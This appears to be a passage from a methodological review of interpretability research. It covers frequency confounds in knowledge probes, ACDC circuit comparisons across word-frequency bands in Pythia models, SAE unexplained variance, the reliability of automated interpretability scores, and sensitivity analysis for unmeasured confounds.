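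Models can also use frequency directly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied questions that ask a model to choose between two entities, such as which has the larger value on some scale. Three predictors were enough to describe the model's choices over the course of training: how often each entity had appeared in the training data, which one the question mentioned first, and the true values. For a phase of training, the model tends to choose the more frequent entity. During that phase, frequency is the correct explanation of the model's choice rather than a confound.

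Whether to control for popularity therefore depends on the claim. A probe used to warn that an answer is probably wrong can rely on popularity, though page views may then work nearly as well with much less effort. But anyone claiming that the model has a signal for its own knowledge needs to show that the probe distinguishes what the model knows from what it doesn't among equally popular subjects. Brzezinka's regression is a test of this kind.

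Even when a probe passes, the control is imperfect because page views are a reasonable but noisy substitute for exposure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of entities in OLMo's training data and found a strong correlation with popularity on Wikipedia. But page views come from a recent period and include views of people who became famous after the model's training data ended. Activations may record exposure better, since *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that linear classifiers can predict from them whether an entity occurred in the training data at all. A familiarity score could therefore predict errors after a control for page views simply because it measures exposure more accurately.

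Researchers can hold a person's popularity constant by comparing different facts about the same person. If a probe predicts that a model knows where someone was born but not where they studied, the person's fame can't explain the difference. Exposure still could, because the training text may mention the person's birthplace far more often than their place of study. In Merullo and colleagues' data, how often a subject and object appear together is the best predictor of whether a relation has a linear representation. Ruling out exposure requires counting how often each fact appears, which is possible only for models with public training data.

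## Whether changing frequency or position changes the computation

Frequency is hard to separate from knowledge when a task depends on facts. In a task that needs no facts, a researcher can replace common words with rare ones and keep everything else the same. If the model then computes the answer differently, an explanation of how the model works should include frequency. But circuits can also look different when the model is doing the same thing, so a researcher might report two mechanisms where there is only one.

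### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. A shortened prompt might be "river candle stone bread … river candle stone", after which the model should predict "bread". The real prompts have 21 tokens, which are five words, a target, ten distractors and the same five words again. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band. There are four bands, each covering a 3.5-fold range. A control condition draws on all four and samples words in proportion to their frequency. The team counted frequencies in the Pythia models' training text, used only lowercase words and matched the bands on word length.

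The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of prompts for each of five conditions in each model. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every frequency band, so rare words barely make the task harder for them. Pythia-70M copies correctly only 30% of the time in the rarest band and 67% in the most common.

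### How pruning can choose different circuits

The circuits come from an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each connection represents one component reading what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. ACDC tests the connections one at a time, replacing the activation each carries with the corresponding activation from a corrupted prompt. In that prompt, random words replace the repeated ones, so there is nothing to copy. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes the connection. In Pythia-1.4B, about 2.8% of the 80,581 connections remain.

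The circuit found can depend on tiny differences when a model has more than one route to the answer. Suppose routes A and B each carry enough information alone, and ACDC removes any component if cutting it changes the output by less than 0.0010. With common words, cutting A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC removes A and must then keep B. With rare words, cutting A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A and removes B. The two circuits have no route in common, although the model uses both routes for both kinds of word.

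There is some evidence that this happens. The team ranked all connections with a second method, which estimates importance from gradients. Of the connections that ACDC had selected in only one condition, 59–84% ranked too low to enter a circuit of the same size, compared with 20–32% of those selected in all five conditions.

### Different structure, similar performance

The paper measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands, by only 0.013 to 0.032, but the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words are also a little bigger. But repeated runs within one band also differ a lot. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections recur in all three runs. Much of the variation therefore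 comes from the method, as it does when SAE features differ between training runs.

To find out whether the differences matter, the team started with a universal core, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They added the connections specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the original condition

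Connections that help only the words they came from would score close to 0, and connections that help all words equally would score 1.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, original condition (points) | Gain, other conditions (points) | Transfer efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 92.6 |
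| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97.0 |

These efficiencies are probably less informative than they look. In all five models, the gain in the original condition equals, after rounding, the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit. But the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition add a negligible amount. The added set therefore seems to include every connection outside the universal core, many of which appear in two, three or four conditions. Connections shared by several bands would be expected to transfer.

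Evidence beyond this test supports a common mechanism. Full circuits score, on average, only 2 to 3 points lower in other conditions than in their own. The universal core is too strict a standard, since it achieves 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but just 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In every model larger than 70M, the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacks.

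In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands score 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands score only 71.7% on the rarer ones. If each circuit were specialised for its own words, scores should drop in both directions. Instead, the rare-word circuits score slightly higher on common words than the common-word circuits, which average 90.7% there. This is probably because the rare-word circuits are larger and include more of the model's redundant routes.

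A second task supports this explanation. The model reads a phrase like "The curtains near the scaffold" and has to prefer "are" to "is". Transfer efficiency between bands is 94–99%, but rare-word circuits are not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer is now better from common words to rare ones.

### How much specialisation could remain

In the copying task, the added connections still help their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, which is significant in all five models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to replacing removed activations with ones from corrupted prompts, because the advantage vanishes when they are replaced with zeros. But with zeros, the three largest models perform near chance, so there is little room for an advantage to show. With average activations, the advantage in those models rose to 4.8 to 6.9 points but was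 no longer statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation is therefore still possible. The test also has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it is at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

An interchange test does not rely on circuits. The team ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the activation at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. At the best layer, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

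This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best layer is usually late. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M it is the last layer, where replacing the activation replaces almost everything the output depends on. The test shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but not that it computes the answer in the same way.

Frequency does affect when the answer appears. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to each layer's activations to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The prediction settles 61–72% of the way through the network for common words and 78–90% of the way through for rare words. The difference grows from 6% of the network's depth in Pythia-70M to 29% in Pythia-1.4B, or about seven of its 24 layers. The team could not explain the delay. One possibility is that rare words start with lower default logits, so the copying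 mechanism has to add more to make them the top prediction.

### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that the transfer test can fail, the team built a case where it should. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After the first cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the second, it has to look the token up in a table it memorised in training, without using the rest of the prompt.

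Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, while disabling the feed-forward blocks in the same layers damaged memory but not copying. The team had therefore established, before running ACDC, that these six models used different mechanisms for copying and memory.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 between runs, while circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can clearly detect a large difference in mechanism, but it is less clear whether it can distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their components, which is probably the more common case in a large model.

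The structural gap was 0.578, while the gap between frequency bands was at most 0.032. A researcher who had compared each gap with the variation between repeated runs would have suspected the right answer in both cases, even without a transfer test.

### Keeping connections or whole components

Many circuit studies score a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in it. This is a much more lenient test than keeping only the connections the algorithm selected. In Pythia-1.4B, one circuit has 2.8% of the connections but involves 44% of the attention heads. If ACDC selects one of a head's outgoing connections and removes fifty, this component-level scoring restores all fifty.

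The universal core's accuracy depends on whether only its own connections are active or its components keep all their connections. The difference is 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where the core fails at the task with only its own connections but seems nearly complete when its components keep all of theirs. A transfer test that kept all the connections would be too easy to pass, because connections outside the circuit could perform the parts of the task that the circuit itself can't.

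### Position within a circuit

ACDC either keeps a connection at every position in the prompt or removes it at every position. If the model uses a connection at one position for rare words and at another for common words, the circuit keeps it at both, and appears to transfer perfectly between rare and common words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that ignoring position can also distort the choice of connections.

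Adding up a connection's importance scores across positions can cause two problems. Scores can cancel, so a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and looks irrelevant. The total can also overestimate importance, so a connection that scores 30 at each of five positions outranks one that scores 100 at a single crucial position. On a standard task for the smallest GPT-2, Haklay and colleagues compared rankings affected by each problem with rankings that weren't. In each case, about 17% of the top 1% of connections differed, versus about 4% when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data. In a second task, scoring each position separately gave circuits that matched the model about as well with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

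The copying study tested whether frequency changes where the model uses a connection. For connections shared by two circuits, it compared how importance was spread over the five repeated words, the only positions where the normal and corrupted prompts differ. The average cosine similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 within a frequency band and 0.978 to 0.990 between bands, a reliable but tiny difference. The study did not extract a separate circuit for each position, so it could not test whether position-specific circuits transfer.

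They did vary the distance over which the model has to copy, by removing the ten distractors. In Pythia-160M, the resulting circuit had a transfer efficiency of 96.7% with the standard one, here calculated from the accuracy of whole circuits. But this figure compares each circuit only with its own accuracy on the other prompts, so it doesn't show that, as with rare and common words, one circuit is simply more complete than the other. The standard circuit scores 92.4% on standard prompts and 88.9% on short ones, while the short-distance circuit scores 80.4% and 82.7%.

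### Repeating a word

In some tasks, a model's behaviour depends strongly on where a researcher measures it. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and recorded the probability a model gave that word at one of two places. Straight after the repetitions, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies. At the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", it usually rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability there averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

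Wang reports this fall in all 13 models tested, but the main statistic makes that result almost inevitable. For each word, it is

drop = (highest probability − probability after 30 copies) / highest probability

The drop is the highest probability minus the probability after 30 copies, so it is never negative, and any irregularity in the curves makes the average drop positive. The average curves are better evidence. They peak before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of 42 tests in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, so the effect is common but not universal.

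The two places differ in position, and the second also adds a new sentence. The wording of that sentence has little influence, as five versions gave average drops of 43–48%. Word frequency explains only 0.3% of the variance in the drop, while the choice of model and sentence explains 18.6%.

An induction head, which copies what followed the current token earlier, could explain part of the contrast. Right after the repetitions, the current token is the repeated word, and each earlier copy was followed by another, so the head would predict the word again. At the end of the new sentence, the current token is "is", which has not occurred before, so the head would have nothing to match. This would explain why the probability stops climbing, but not why it falls.

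Wang tried to find the cause by replacing the 30 copies with random words, with 30 copies of "table", or with words related to the target. The target's probability fell below 0.1% with random words or "table", and to 1–3% with related words. None of these replacements contains the target, so they show only that the word needs to be in the prompt. To separate repetition from length, Wang would need a prompt with a few copies of the target and enough other words to keep the length the same.

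Attention would have predicted the model's behaviour poorly here. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention from the end of the new sentence to the repeated words rose from 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with 30, while the word's probability fell. These measurements cover only ten words, but the same pattern appeared in two other models.

### Grammar with rare words

Copying a word requires no knowledge of it, which may be why frequency has so little effect on copying circuits. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical sometimes does require knowing its words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) adapts an existing test in which a model sees two nearly identical sentences and should give a higher probability to the grammatical one. It contains 1,000 generated pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts at three levels of word frequency. The common words occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per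 billion words of text, and the rarest 16 to 160 times.

Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable, but accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5 points across seven models, from about 77.5% to 76.0%. Rare words also split into more tokens, which could have caused the fall. When White and Arase compared only pairs with nearly the same number of tokens, accuracy fell in every model, by an average of 2.4 points. Only a third of the pairs met this condition, so the larger fall may partly reflect which pairs remained.

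Accuracy changed much more on some tests than it did on average. White and Arase also asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. By this measure, accuracy on one test of passive sentences fell by 15 points. In one pair, the model has to accept "Splicers weren't readjusted" and reject "Splicers weren't flounced", because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Accuracy also fell by 18 points on a test that depends on the gender of nouns like "bhikkhuni".

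Accuracy on subject-verb agreement stayed about the same or improved with rarer nouns. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", the correct verb is "has", but "sergeants have" is a plausible sequence. Replacing the nouns with "gamine" and "zombis" makes that misleading sequence less familiar. On this kind of sentence, accuracy rose by an average of 9 points when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities and 5 points when they asked the model directly.

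This pattern suggests, but doesn't establish, that the models apply much the same grammar to rare words but know less about them, because the researchers didn't examine the models' internals. Some of the decline comes from the sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged pairs from eight contrasts on which the models had declined. When they made a choice, they were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest, and the share of pairs they couldn't decide on doubled to 32.5%. Keeping only the pairs that at least two of them judged correctly reduced the models' decline from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

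### Interpreting a difference between circuits

Suppose the researcher studying famous people extracts one circuit from prompts with famous names and another from prompts with obscure ones. If the circuits share few connections, she should repeat each extraction several times before interpreting the difference. A difference no larger than the variation between runs reflects the extraction algorithm, ACDC, rather than the model. Even a larger difference may mean only that ACDC kept different redundant routes for the two sets of prompts.

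A researcher can then test each circuit on the other group's names, keeping only that circuit's connections. If both circuits work equally well, she has no reason to report two mechanisms, although the model might still use the same connections at different positions. If one fails, it may just be incomplete, so she should enlarge it before drawing a conclusion. If both circuits are large enough and each still fails on the other group's names, that would be good evidence of different mechanisms.

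The model will probably also answer more accurately about famous people. That would show that the difference between the groups affects its output, which neither circuit comparison can establish. But the same accuracy gap could appear if the model used one mechanism to recall facts about both groups and had stored fewer facts about obscure people.

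## How much unexplained variance should count as a warning

Some variance nearly always stays unexplained, however carefully a researcher describes activations or controls for frequency, position and norm. But "unexplained variance" can refer to two different quantities, and a large value is a warning for only one of them.

The first is the part of the activations that a description fails to reconstruct, which FVU measures for an SAE. A large FVU counts against the description, because conclusions drawn from the features apply only to the part they reconstruct, and the model may also use the rest.

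Unexplained variance can mean the part of a result that frequency, position and norm fail to explain. In an invented example of a probe for whether a model knows a person, these three explained 43% of the variance in the probe's score and left 57%. The remainder doesn't count against the probe, because it leaves room for the proposed concept, here the person's fame, to explain something the other three don't. But it may also be noise or the effect of an unmeasured confound. A very small remainder would be more worrying, because if frequency, position and norm almost fully predict the score, there is little reason to bring in fame.

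Noise matters more for a probe's score than for an SAE's error. The score depends partly on chance, because a probe trained on different names would score the same activation differently. An SAE's error is a fixed function of the activation, so it isn't random measurement error.

### Why no fixed cutoff works

A rule such as "explain at least 90% of the variance" is not enough, because the Qwen SAE that Delisle and Tan trained would pass it easily while missing a third of the content. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either, as Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, describes one way this can happen: on another artificial dataset, some encoders reconstructed the data well by exploiting the overlap between true directions, without recovering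 the directions themselves.

A researcher can also pass a cutoff by letting more features be active at once. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that summarise satellite data for each pixel of a map. In that study, the share of variance explained depended mainly on the number of active features per pixel. An SAE with 500 active features would pass more easily than one with 50, but a person would have ten times as many active features to interpret.

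In a regression, the share of variance explained depends on which examples the researcher includes. If she tested only moderately famous people, fame would vary less and would explain less of the variance in the probe's score, even though the model had not changed.

Unexplained variance therefore needs a point of comparison. A null baseline shows how much variance an uninformative description would leave unexplained, repeated measurements show how much of a result is noise, and a test for structure shows whether the unexplained variance follows a pattern.

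### Comparison with a null baseline

The satellite vectors come from two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera. SAEs with 16 active features left 2.7% of the variance unexplained for AlphaEarth and 8.4% for Tessera, so only the AlphaEarth SAE would pass a cutoff of 95% explained variance. SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at random values left 22% and 47% unexplained. Learning the directions removed 88% of that error for AlphaEarth and 82% for Tessera, so most of the difference between the two trained SAEs comes from Tessera's vectors being harder to reconstruct.

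The result depends on the choice of baseline. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE's error was about two-thirds smaller than the frozen decoder's, but less than a third smaller than the soft-frozen decoder's. Principal components are another reasonable baseline because they aren't chosen to be interpretable. With 64 active features, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained rebuilt the content better than both a fixed and an adaptive version of 64 principal components. The SAEs' content error therefore seems less alarming, though it is still not small.

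A score for a specific property needs both a lower and an upper reference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test of how well SAE features recover piece positions from a transformer trained on chess games. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a randomly initialised model and 0.98 for linear probes on the trained model. The gap above 0.01 shows that the SAEs found something the model had learned, and the gap below 0.98 shows that the activations contained information the SAEs missed.

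The same study shows how a baseline can expose a confound. At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the SAE features still scored 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. Probes on the random model scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, a right players lose as the game goes on. A probe can therefore do well by detecting how far into the game a move comes, which is close to its position in the text.

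The researcher with the fame regression could train the same kind of probe on a model with random weights and repeat the regression. Such a model contains no information about the people named, so if adding fame still raised R² by 0.03, the increase would come from something about the names' tokens that her three controls had missed.

### Noise between repeated measurements

In the satellite study, retraining an SAE from another random seed changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. The 19-point gap between the AlphaEarth SAE and its baseline is therefore far too large to be noise. Automated interpretability scores are much less stable.

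van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four such scores on SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. All four test an explanation that a language model has written from example texts, but they measure different things:

- simulation: how well a second language model can predict the feature's activations from the explanation
- detection: how well it can pick out the texts in which the feature is active
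- fuzzing: the test with marked tokens that Heap and colleagues used
- purity: whether the feature's strongest activations occur only in texts that express the concept

The team changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of ten examples from each feature's 100 most activating texts, two explaining models, three paraphrases of each explanation and three types of SAE. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

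ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between runs. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means each feature's score is the same in every run, and an ICC of 0 means the scores show no stable differences between features. Reliability is usually considered poor when the ICC is below 0.5.

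With a new draw of examples, the ICC was between −0.08 and 0.35 for every score and model. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is near zero. Paraphrasing the explanation gave much higher ICCs, from 0.65 to 0.93, for every score except fuzzing, which had about 0.25.

The paper's appendix divides the variance among the five choices, with figures slightly different from those in its main text:

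| Model and score | Text collection (%) | Draw of examples (%) | Explaining model (%) | Wording (%) | Type of SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
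| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The text collection and the draw together account for 59–88% of the variance for Pythia and 37–86% for Apertus. Each row adds up to about 100% with no share for differences between features, so these are shares of the variance that the five choices produce, not of all the variance in the scores. They still show that a difference between two papers' SAEs could easily come from their choice of texts.

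Some of the variation in scores between text collections may reflect real differences in content, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

For Pythia, the average simulation score over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Averaging over more than 200 features would almost cancel out independent sampling noise, so something else probably differed between these runs. In one case, all five draws gave nearly the same explanation of a feature, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that explanations agree therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

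Noise is most harmful when a researcher picks out individual features. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice the overlap expected by chance, though they accept that a lower ICC can be good enough for some purposes.

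Heap and colleagues compare trained and random transformers mainly by using averages over 100 features, which are less noisy than individual scores. Their finding about features that respond to many tokens and are still easy to explain relies on individual scores, but noise would be more likely to obscure that pattern than to create it.

In the fame example, the researcher could retrain her probe several times on different names and score the same activations each time. Suppose 20% of the variance in scores comes from retraining. No property of the names being scored could explain that part, so only 37 of the 57 percentage points are left to explain. Fame's 3 points would then be 8% of what is left rather than 5%.

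### Structure in what is left

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAE errors follow a pattern. They took published SAEs for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B and ran them on about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, because SAEs rebuild early tokens more easily and they didn't want position to affect the result. For each SAE, they then fitted a linear map B that predicts the error from the activation:

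x − x̂ ≈ Bx

On new activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It explained less for SAEs that were larger or had more active features. A similar regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, although it did worse in the first and last few layers.

The map that predicts the errors does more than correct the norm of SAE reconstructions, which tends to be too small, here by about 10%. A map that only corrected the norm would predict an error in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5.

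Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error's length from the token's identity, the activation norm, the number of active features and the language model's loss. Each did much worse than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. A token's frequency depends only on its identity, so frequency can't predict the error better than identity does. So neither frequency nor norm alone can explain the pattern in later layers.

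They then measured what neither the SAE nor the linear map explains:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R² of x̂ + Bx as a prediction of x

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the SAE error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew by orders of magnitude with the same number of active features. Larger SAEs reduced only the linearly predictable part. Engels and colleagues infer that the linearly predictable part contains features a larger SAE would learn, while the nonlinear part contains few of them. If the trend continues, enlarging SAEs alone will never remove the nonlinear part.

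Other tests weakly support the distinction. New SAEs trained on the two parts left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points easier to explain. When Engels and colleagues put either part back into the language model, its loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's performance, even if SAEs can't easily describe it.

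An error can be predictable without being meaningful. If a researcher describes activations by their first ten principal components, the error is whatever lies in the remaining components. A linear map from the activations predicts that error perfectly, whether or not those components encode anything. High predictability shows that a description consistently omits the same directions. To find out whether those directions matter, a researcher has to change the activations along them and measure the effect on the output.

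The test needs a change to work for the fame regression. A linear probe's score is a linear function of the activation, so it would be no surprise if the activation predicted the remainder. The researcher should instead test whether variables outside the model predict it, such as the name's length in letters or its language of origin. If the language predicts the remainder, she has found a confound to add to the regression.

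### How much of the activation a finding covers

Even when an SAE reconstructs activations almost perfectly, researchers usually interpret only a few of its features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured how much those few cover. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the last token's activation at layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2. He selected 15 features that respond strongly to a particular name when it is the answer and weakly when it is the repeated name.

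The whole SAE explains 99.7% of the variance, but these 15 features explain only 30.7%. A researcher who reported the 99.7% figure alongside an interpretation of the 15 features would greatly overstate how much she had explained.

The high figure is also easier to reach than on ordinary text, because every prompt follows the same template with 16 names, seven places and seven objects. The 30.7% isn't the share of the activation that concerns the task. Some of the remaining variance must reflect the place, the object and the order of the names, but other features may also carry information about the answer.

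Coverage is also a poor guide to importance. When Munigety removed all 15 features, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, and the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Removing a single feature lowered that difference by about 0.7 on prompts where that feature's name was the answer and had almost no effect on others. The features contribute to the answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without them.

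### How strong an unmeasured confound would have to be

Adding fame to the regression raised R² from 0.43 to 0.46. A confound that the researcher didn't measure could have produced this increase. She can't test for it directly, but *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) gives a method for calculating how strong it would need to be to explain the increase.

The first step is the partial R² of fame, which is the share of the previously unexplained variance that fame explains:

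partial R² = (0.46 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.03 / 0.57 ≈ 0.053

The next step converts this to a ratio of explained to unexplained variance:

f² = partial R² / (1 − partial R²) ≈ 0.053 / 0.947 ≈ 0.056

The robustness value is then

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) ≈ ½ (√(0.003 + 0.222) − 0.056) ≈ 0.21

An unmeasured confound that explains 21% of the remaining variance in both fame and the probe's score could reduce the association between them to zero, but one that explains less than 21% of each could not. The remaining variance is what is left in fame after accounting for frequency, position and norm, and what is left in the score after accounting for those three and fame.

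A confound can also be weak on one side and strong on the other. To remove the association, it needs

(share of score) × (share of fame) / (1 − share of fame) ≥ f²

which gives these combinations for the example:

| Share of remaining variance in fame (%) | Share of remaining variance in score needed (%) |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 5.6 |

In the worst case, where the confound explains all the remaining variance in the score, it needs to explain only 5.3% of the remaining variance in fame. This percentage always equals the partial R² of fame.

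More data wouldn't make the result more robust. Fame's t-statistic would be about 10.5 with 2,000 names and about 33 with 20,000. Both are highly significant, but the robustness value is 0.21 in each case, because a confound doesn't average out as the sample grows.

The calculation applies to the coefficient of fame in a linear regression, and it assumes that adding the missing confound would give the right answer. It doesn't distinguish confounds from mediators, so the researcher still has to decide which variables belong in the regression. Strictly, it also requires R² values from the data used to fit the regression. The example uses R² values from new data, but with thousands of names and four predictors, the difference would be tiny.

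The calculation doesn't assume a single confound or a linear effect. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain in their guide to *sensemakr*, software for these calculations, that a single confound is the worst case for any group of confounds with the same total strength. The group can include nonlinear effects of variables that the regression already includes as linear terms.

Whether 0.21 is reassuring depends on what else could be related to both fame and the score. For comparison, frequency alone explains 0.15 of the 0.72 of the score's variance that position and norm leave unexplained, which is also about 21%. If some unmeasured property of names were as strong as frequency, and as closely related to fame as to the score, it could remove nearly all of fame's effect. The language of a name might be such a property, since a model trained mostly on English text will process English names differently,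 and the most famous people in an English dataset are probably more likely to have English names.

Cinelli and Hazlett warn that informal comparisons like this usually make a result look safer than it is. In a simulation, they left out a confound exactly as strong as a measured variable. The true effect was zero, but the regression estimated 0.5. A researcher using the measured variable as an informal guide would have concluded that such a confound could reduce the estimate only to 0.31. Their method, which corrects for the missing confound's effect on the comparison, gave zero, the true effect.

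They decline to say what robustness value is high enough. Their main example is a survey of people from Darfur, in which those injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace. Injury explains only 2.2% of the remaining variance in attitudes, less than half of fame's share in the invented example. But the attackers knew almost nothing about individuals within a village except their gender, so an unmeasured factor is unlikely to be as closely related to injury as gender is. Even a factor three times as strong as gender would reduce the estimated effect only from 0.097 to about 0.03. The researcher studying fame has no comparable reason to think she has measured the most important confound, so her result is weaker evidence even though fame explains more of the variance.

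### Standards that depend on the use

A monitor that warns of wrong answers can rely on popularity, so a large amount of unexplained variance matters little. It should be judged by the cost of its mistakes on the texts it will be used on. Munigety assumed that a missed error costs $50, that a false alarm costs $0.42 and that 2% of answers are wrong. Under these assumptions, errors would cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries without a monitor and about $9 with the best one. Which monitor is best depends on the assumptions, but choosing one doesn't require a cutoff for variance explained.

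Loose standards also suit exploratory work, in which a researcher uses features or probes to decide what to test next. A false lead results in one extra experiment, while a strict rule could make her discard a real effect. Cinelli and Hazlett similarly argue that journals shouldn't reject studies of important questions just because a plausible confound could overturn their findings, as long as the studies report how strong the confound would have to be.

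Changing a model's behaviour requires stricter evidence. When Munigety reworded the prompts, each name feature still perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts without that name, but a simple text search would also pass this test. The average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the name "Sid" from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher who relied on the detection result would have greatly overestimated how well she could control the model by editing these features.

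Circuits built from SAE features have a related problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work that keeps the SAE's error in the circuit as an extra component. Removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the circuit depends on a component that nobody has interpreted. Anyone who claims that the features alone explain the behaviour should have to show that the circuit still works without the error.

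The strictest standard should apply to claims that a model lacks something. Suppose the researcher searches an SAE for a feature that represents whether the model knows a person and finds none. If the SAE leaves a third of the content unexplained, the signal could easily be in the unexplained part. Even a content FVU of 1% wouldn't rule it out, because a signal can affect the output without taking up much variance. She would need to train a probe on the SAE's error, and if the probe found nothing, that would still rule out only signals that this kind of probe can find.
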